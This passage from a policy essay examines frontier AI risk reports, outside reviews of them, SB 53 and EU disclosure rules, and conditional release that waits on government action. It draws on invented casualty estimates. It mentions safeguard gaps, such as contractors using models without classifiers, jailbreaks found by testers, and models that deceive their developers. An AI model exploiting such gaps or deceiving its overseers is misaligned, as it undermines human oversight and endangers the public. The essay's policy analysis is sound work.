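Anthropic found the classifier gap itself, but readers can't tell what else it missed or left out. Its policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. As in Anthropic's promises to delay, "highly capable" refers only to automating AI research. Anthropic could therefore redact most of a weapons chapter without having to get an outside review.

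When the rule does apply, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees nearly everything, and publishes an opinion on the reasoning and on whether the redactions were fair. Anthropic's changelog records that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026. The trust had not done so when the August report appeared.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed other chapters on different terms. For the February chapter on automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and the updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report (METR, 2026). For the August chapter on misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did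 neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

In the most useful of these reviews, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. METR had seen extensive private data, so its doubts carry more weight than those of someone with only the public report. None of these reviews covered the weapons chapters. MCNAIR did review Anthropic's weapons judgement, but only for one model, Mythos 5.1.

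### What California and the EU require

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the law now requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| For the public | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
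| For the authorities | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | The full framework and model report, including why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion |
| Incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to list the attackers its misuse safeguards don't stop. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whoever receives the help. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so a company that called its total risk low after studying only novices might break that rule. The Code comes closer to requiring the fourth item of a useful disclosure, because a signatory must describe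 the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. But the signatory gives that description to the EU's AI Office and need not publish it in full.

The human-feedback gap would probably not have counted as an incident under California's SB 53. The law covers events that cause injury or other actual harm, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but not a safeguard that was off for eleven months with no known victim. Under the Code, a company must update its model report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, and a discovery that changes a risk rating seems to qualify.

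Companies have begun to write separate documents for these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers cyberattacks as well as weapons. Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency page that it has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its own policy.

### Telling attackers where to look

Disclosure could help the attackers it describes, and how much it helps them depends on the detail. A national weapons programme learns almost nothing from being told that classifiers might not stop it. But if Anthropic had announced in 2025 that contractors could use its models without classifiers, terrorists would have learned that they could avoid the classifiers by getting a job as a contractor. A developer can usually publish the kinds of attacker its safeguards were not built to stop, and the size of the risk, while keeping secret any ways around the safeguards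 that still work.

The United States has faced the same tradeoff in regulating chemical plants. The Environmental Protection Agency requires plants that handle dangerous chemicals to describe the worst release they could have. In 1999, Congress restricted access to these descriptions because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. Members of the public could still read paper copies for up to ten plants a month in federal reading rooms, and emergency planners kept their access.

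Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic redacted one of the eight routes to misuse that it analysed in February, so outsiders know that the route exists but can't judge whether the safeguards cover it. A company may redact more than it needs to. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the August chapter on misalignment, and the review included the criticism that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

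Confidential reporting solves part of this problem. A developer could give a regulator the open routes and its estimates for each state, and publish only the totals. Government specialists may also find things the company missed. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

A regulator with legal powers can also insist on an answer. In September, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Among other things, he still wanted to know which models and dates the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones.

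### Why disclosure is not consent

A patient who reads about the risks of an operation can avoid them by refusing it, but someone who reads that a model might help a state make a more lethal virus could still be infected by that virus even if she refuses to use the model. Most of the people at risk will never open a report of nearly 200 pages, so their silence doesn't indicate whether they accept the risks it describes.

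David Hume made a similar point in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) when he argued against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by leaping into the sea. People exposed to a pandemic have even less choice, because they have no way to leave.

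If every risk needed the agreement of everyone exposed, however, nobody could drive a car or open a chemical plant. Sven Ove Hansson's "Ethical Criteria of Risk Exposure" (2003) proposes a more workable test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, each of us puts others at some risk by driving, and gains from living in a society where people drive.

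By this test, a release might be acceptable without anyone's consent, but the developer would have to show that the people at risk also share the benefits, including people in countries where it doesn't offer the model. Anthropic argues in its reports that its work as a leading AI company benefits the world enough to justify the risks. That may be true, but Anthropic is judging its own case, and its argument concerns total benefits more than who receives them.

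Elected representatives can accept some risks on the public's behalf, and they need honest information to do it well. Disclosing a risk makes it possible for them to decide legitimately whether to accept it, but disclosure is not a substitute for that decision, especially for people they do not represent.

### Candour as a licence to proceed

A developer that has admitted a danger may feel freer to go ahead. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested a similar effect in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company with lawyers and a public reputation is in a very different position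 from a laboratory volunteer, but the result shows that disclosure can make an adviser less careful.

Anthropic's reporting system also allows this kind of disclosure. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

More concretely, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to the attackers covered by its novel-weapons threshold. Until May, according to The Next Web, that threshold had applied to AI that could "significantly help" them, so the admission would have been hard to distinguish from a finding that the models had met it. The new wording requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, and Anthropic concluded that its models did not. It was open about both the possible uplift and the change of wording, and it kept selling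 the models.

However, Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, changed his mind after Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up.

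Before testing a model, a developer could publish which result would stop the release. Disclosing the risk would then be less likely to serve as permission to release the model. If the developer later changed the rule, readers would at least know what the old one would have required.

Evaluators inside the company could check whether it observes the limit. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that the company could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. These evaluators might notice a disabled classifier long before an outsider could. To judge the risk from state weapons programmes, they would also need biologists and probably access to government secrets. If they concluded that a release was too dangerous, they could tell the public but could not stop the release.

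## Making release depend on government action

An outside evaluator can't stop a release, but a developer can commit to a conditional release. The developer finishes the model but keeps it from the general public until a government has done something about the attackers its safeguards don't stop.

In case A of the invented example, government action that cut state misuse from 12 expected deaths a year to 4 would bring the total from 17 to 9, under the limit of 10. If officials give the company a classified briefing and nobody acts differently afterwards, the total stays at 17.

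### What a government could do

| Government act | How it could lower the risk from states | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat assessment | The developer learns which weapons programmes exist, where they are stuck and which customers are fronts | It changes nothing unless someone acts on it |
| Testing before release | Government specialists look for help that only experts could use, and for ways past the safeguards | The developer still has to fix what they find |
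| Help with securing the weights | Agencies vet staff, watch for foreign spies and stage practice break-ins | It does nothing about misuse through ordinary accounts |
| Time to patch critical systems | Power companies, hospitals and others fix their software before attackers get the model | It works only against hacking |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check what customers order and who they are | A state may be able to make its own DNA |
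| Sanctions and deterrence | Fewer states start a weapons programme or use what it makes | The effect is hard to measure |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for better threat intelligence. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes that governments and companies develop a shared understanding of the threat, and that a government set up a hub where they could exchange warnings in real time. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) calls for two-way channels for sharing information about weapons threats, with legal protection for companies that share it. A warning from such a channel would lower the risk if it led a developer to close a front company's account.

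Government intelligence can also settle a release decision without lowering the risk. A developer that can't tell whether it is in case A, with a total of 17, or case B, with a total of 7, has an expected total of 12 and should hold the model back. If an agency showed that the states in question would gain little from the model, as in case B, the developer could release it. The developer would have to give equal weight to a briefing that supported case A.

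Help with security reduces only the harm that comes from theft. If 3 of the 17 deaths come from theft of the weights, as we supposed earlier, even perfect security would leave the other 14.

For hacking, a government can probably help most by getting software flaws fixed faster. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to have enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. It also wants binding timetables for operators of critical infrastructure to install fixes. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start, but Anthropic could not make anyone install an update.

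To guard against biological weapons, Anthropic proposes requiring companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesisers, to screen sequences and verify customers who want dangerous ones. This would probably hinder a small group more than a state, but it could still hinder a state programme that buys through front companies to keep its work secret.

Deterrence works earlier, by reducing the number of attempts. Anthropic asks for laboratories and forensic teams that could quickly trace an outbreak to its source, because a state that expects to be identified has more reason to fear retaliation. But a developer would find it hard to check by a given date whether a foreign government had become more afraid of retaliation.

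Several acts together may achieve what none could alone. Suppose warnings about front companies prevent half of state misuse, and DNA screening prevents a third of what is left:

> After warnings: 12 × 1/2 = 6
>
> After screening: 6 × 2/3 = 4

The total is then 9, even if screening does nothing about organised groups. A developer that added a half and a third would subtract 10 deaths and get 2, which is too low because screening can't prevent an attack that the warnings have already prevented.

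### What makes a condition real

A company that promises to release a model "when governments are ready" has promised very little, because it can decide for itself when that is. A condition that would constrain the company has four parts.

| Part | Invented example for case A | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named government | The US government, through one agency that has agreed to the task | Each government could leave the work to another |
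| A named act | The agency warns the developer within two days if a customer for advanced biology tools is a suspected front | The company could count any meeting with officials |
| A deadline | 1 July | The wait could drag on with nobody under pressure to finish |
| A stated default | The model stays with vetted users, and the developer reconsiders in six months | The company could release the model anyway when a rival did |

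The most important detail is what the developer will do if the government does not act. If it will release the model on 1 July regardless, the condition is only a waiting period, and the total on 2 July could still be 17. If it will keep the model restricted, government inaction leaves the public no worse protected than before. A deadline is still useful in that case, because officials know when they need to finish and the developer has to reconsider other ways of reducing the risk.

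A developer might be tempted to release on the strength of a government's promise. If p is the chance that the government follows through, then:

> Expected total = 17 − 8p

If the government is as likely to act as not, the expected total is 13. For the total to fall below 10, the developer would need to be more than 87.5% sure that the government will act. Few promises about future government programmes deserve that much confidence, so it is safer to wait until the government has acted.

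The protection also has to last. If the agency loses its budget a year later and stops sending warnings, state misuse could again cause 12 deaths a year. A developer that hosts its model can then go back to serving only vetted users, and should say beforehand that it will. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer that releases them should count only protection that would survive a change of government, such as repairs to software.

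Someone outside the company should judge whether the condition has been met, since the company loses money every week it waits. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could do this if they had the necessary security clearances.

### What governments do now

Testing is the most developed kind of government involvement. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several leading models before or soon after release. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in spring 2026 to test models from three more companies before release, according to Just Security.

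Testing before launch may not settle whether a model stays available. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Yet on 12 June, within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

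The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it had seen a demonstration of the technique exposing a few minor flaws that were already public. In *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*, Siddiqui (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic released successors to both models in September.

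This shows that the US government can already stop a model very quickly. But it is a poor template for conditional release, because the order came after the public had the model, and Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it would have to fix.

The regular American process is voluntary. An executive order in June created a 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models that are best at hacking, but gave them no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September,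 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The White House's AI vetting plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A state attacker that prefers a model it can run privately might then choose from models that no American agency had examined.

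On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Better audits might have caught Anthropic's human-feedback gap sooner, but they wouldn't give a developer any new protection against a foreign weapons programme.

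Members of Congress have proposed stronger government powers over AI models. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

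President Trump has not encouraged such laws. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A developer that wants the US government to meet its condition for release would therefore do better to name something an agency can do under its existing powers, such as testing a model or passing on a warning.

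International declarations are even vaguer. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's office has said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

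As far as the public can tell, none of these measures delays a release until a government has reduced the risk from particular attackers. Even under the Senate draft, a model could be released unless the government stepped in, whereas a conditional release would require the government to act first.

### Anthropic's hopes and its proposals

Anthropic once hoped for government help against states. To get it, the company planned to announce when a model crossed a danger threshold and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. By February 2026, when it revised its policy, it had found the thresholds much less clear than expected, and it admits that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for others to act. It now calls government engagement "a long-term project" that does not happen by itself as AI improves.

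The Anthropic employee who led the revision was blunter in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Company leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed programmes by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as deploying models only in very limited settings. The post argues that Anthropic should not slow down this way on its own, partly because others might think it was raising a false alarm.

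That is a serious argument against a pause, but a weaker one against a conditional release. Anthropic showed this six weeks after the post, when it restricted Mythos Preview without stopping its research. The argument also concerns protection good enough to defeat states, but a limit on total risk doesn't require that much protection.

Anthropic's old approach lacked most of the features of a real condition. It relied on governments in general and set no date for them to act. Its default was a pause, which Anthropic could and did remove by rewriting its own policy. The post also quotes METR's original advice on such policies, which suggested a different default. A company might continue if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This would at least make the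 company admit what it is doing, though the total in case A would still be 17.

Anthropic's June framework separates companies' duties from society's defences. Large developers would have to test for catastrophic risks and hire an independent evaluator. An agency could seek fines, block further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Governments would invest in DNA screening, disease surveillance, software repair and the other defences. Many of these would reduce the risk from attackers whom safeguards were not built to stop, but Anthropic does not propose making releases wait for any of them.

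One of the framework's options could also hamper the government when it knows more than the company. To prevent arbitrary decisions, this option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the required reports or reviews were missing or inadequate, or if the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If government spies discovered a weapons programme using the model, the agency might have to persuade the evaluator before acting. Anthropic suggests elsewhere in the framework that an agency could eventually evaluate models itself, which would solve this problem.

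In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation. Testing by government agencies or organisations they license would be mandatory. The government could block commercial releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process designed to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

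Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. This would slow the automation of AI research, but it would not itself delay a public release. A similar wait before release might be long enough to repair software, but it would be far too short to prepare for a new virus.

Lifland, who wants a longer slowdown, agrees that the government should be able to block releases. He expects judgements to be disputed under any process, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well, but he thinks government control is better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

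### Whether governments would do their part

Governments may act too slowly for release to depend on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. If a developer waits a year for a new law, an open model may offer attackers the same help as the developer's model before the law passes.

But governments can take some kinds of action quickly. The White House finished its testing framework about two months after the order, and the June directive took effect the same evening. Disease surveillance and stockpiles take years, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a developer should not make a release depend on them unless it is prepared to wait that long. It can instead ask for warnings, tests and urgent repairs, and use the deadline to limit the delay.

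Companies might also capture the process. A developer could choose a condition it knows officials will meet, such as a briefing, and then advertise the release as government-approved. It could also lobby for tests that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. Such suspicions are harder to dispel when the process is secret. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process that could influence how companies build and use advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential.

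Publishing the condition in advance would make this harder, because outsiders could object that a briefing saves nobody. The developer should also publish how many deaths it expects the act to prevent, or a range if necessary. For tests, Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one. The terms of the condition can be public even if the details of a foreign weapons programme stay secret.

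Another worry is that officials may want the model for themselves. An agency that tests a powerful hacking model before anyone else has it also gets an early look at a useful weapon, and may prefer that some flaws stay unfixed. The government's response to Mythos Preview showed signs of mixed motives. Just Security reported that several federal agencies worked around a presidential ban on Anthropic's technology to test the model's defensive uses, while the administration resisted Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access. Officials may have resisted only because they feared leaks. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

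The developer can reduce this danger by carefully choosing which government act a release depends on and which agency performs it. Requiring that the agency has had access for 30 days would give a spy agency exactly what it wants, while it would gain nothing from a requirement that operators have repaired certain flaws. Testers should belong to a body that does not carry out hacking or weapons work, and they should not be able to keep a copy of the model. Neither precaution would stop a government that was determined to take the model, but at least the developer would not have made that government's access a condition of release.

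### What one government can achieve

No American or British law can bind a foreign weapons programme, but many of the actions in question don't depend on doing so. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from every government's hackers, and a developer that receives a warning can close an account without permission from the state behind it.

National action has limits because some DNA suppliers and AI developers are abroad. A programme that can't buy DNA from an American supplier may find a foreign one that doesn't screen its orders, so a developer should reduce the benefit it claims for screening. Foreign developers can also release models without any such condition. Lifland thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He is mainly concerned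 about losing control of future systems, but the same problem arises if a careful developer waits while a careless foreign one releases its model.

The White House has made a little progress by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might help the two governments deal with a terrorist group that threatens both, but it would be much less useful against a secret programme run by one of them.

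Finally, a release condition that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A developer that promised to release its model once no state could possibly misuse it would never release it, and would mislead officials and customers if it pretended otherwise. The same is true if the condition requires action from an agency that has no power to take it.

In Case A, novices and organised groups account for 5 deaths, so government action has to bring deaths from state misuse below 5, not to zero. Whether that is achievable depends on the threat. Many large companies could realistically repair software within a few months, but no government could make the world safe from engineered viruses by next summer. If no available action would bring the total under the limit, the developer should say plainly that it is withholding the model. Critics could then challenge the limit or the estimate of 12, instead of waiting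 for a government to do something it cannot do.
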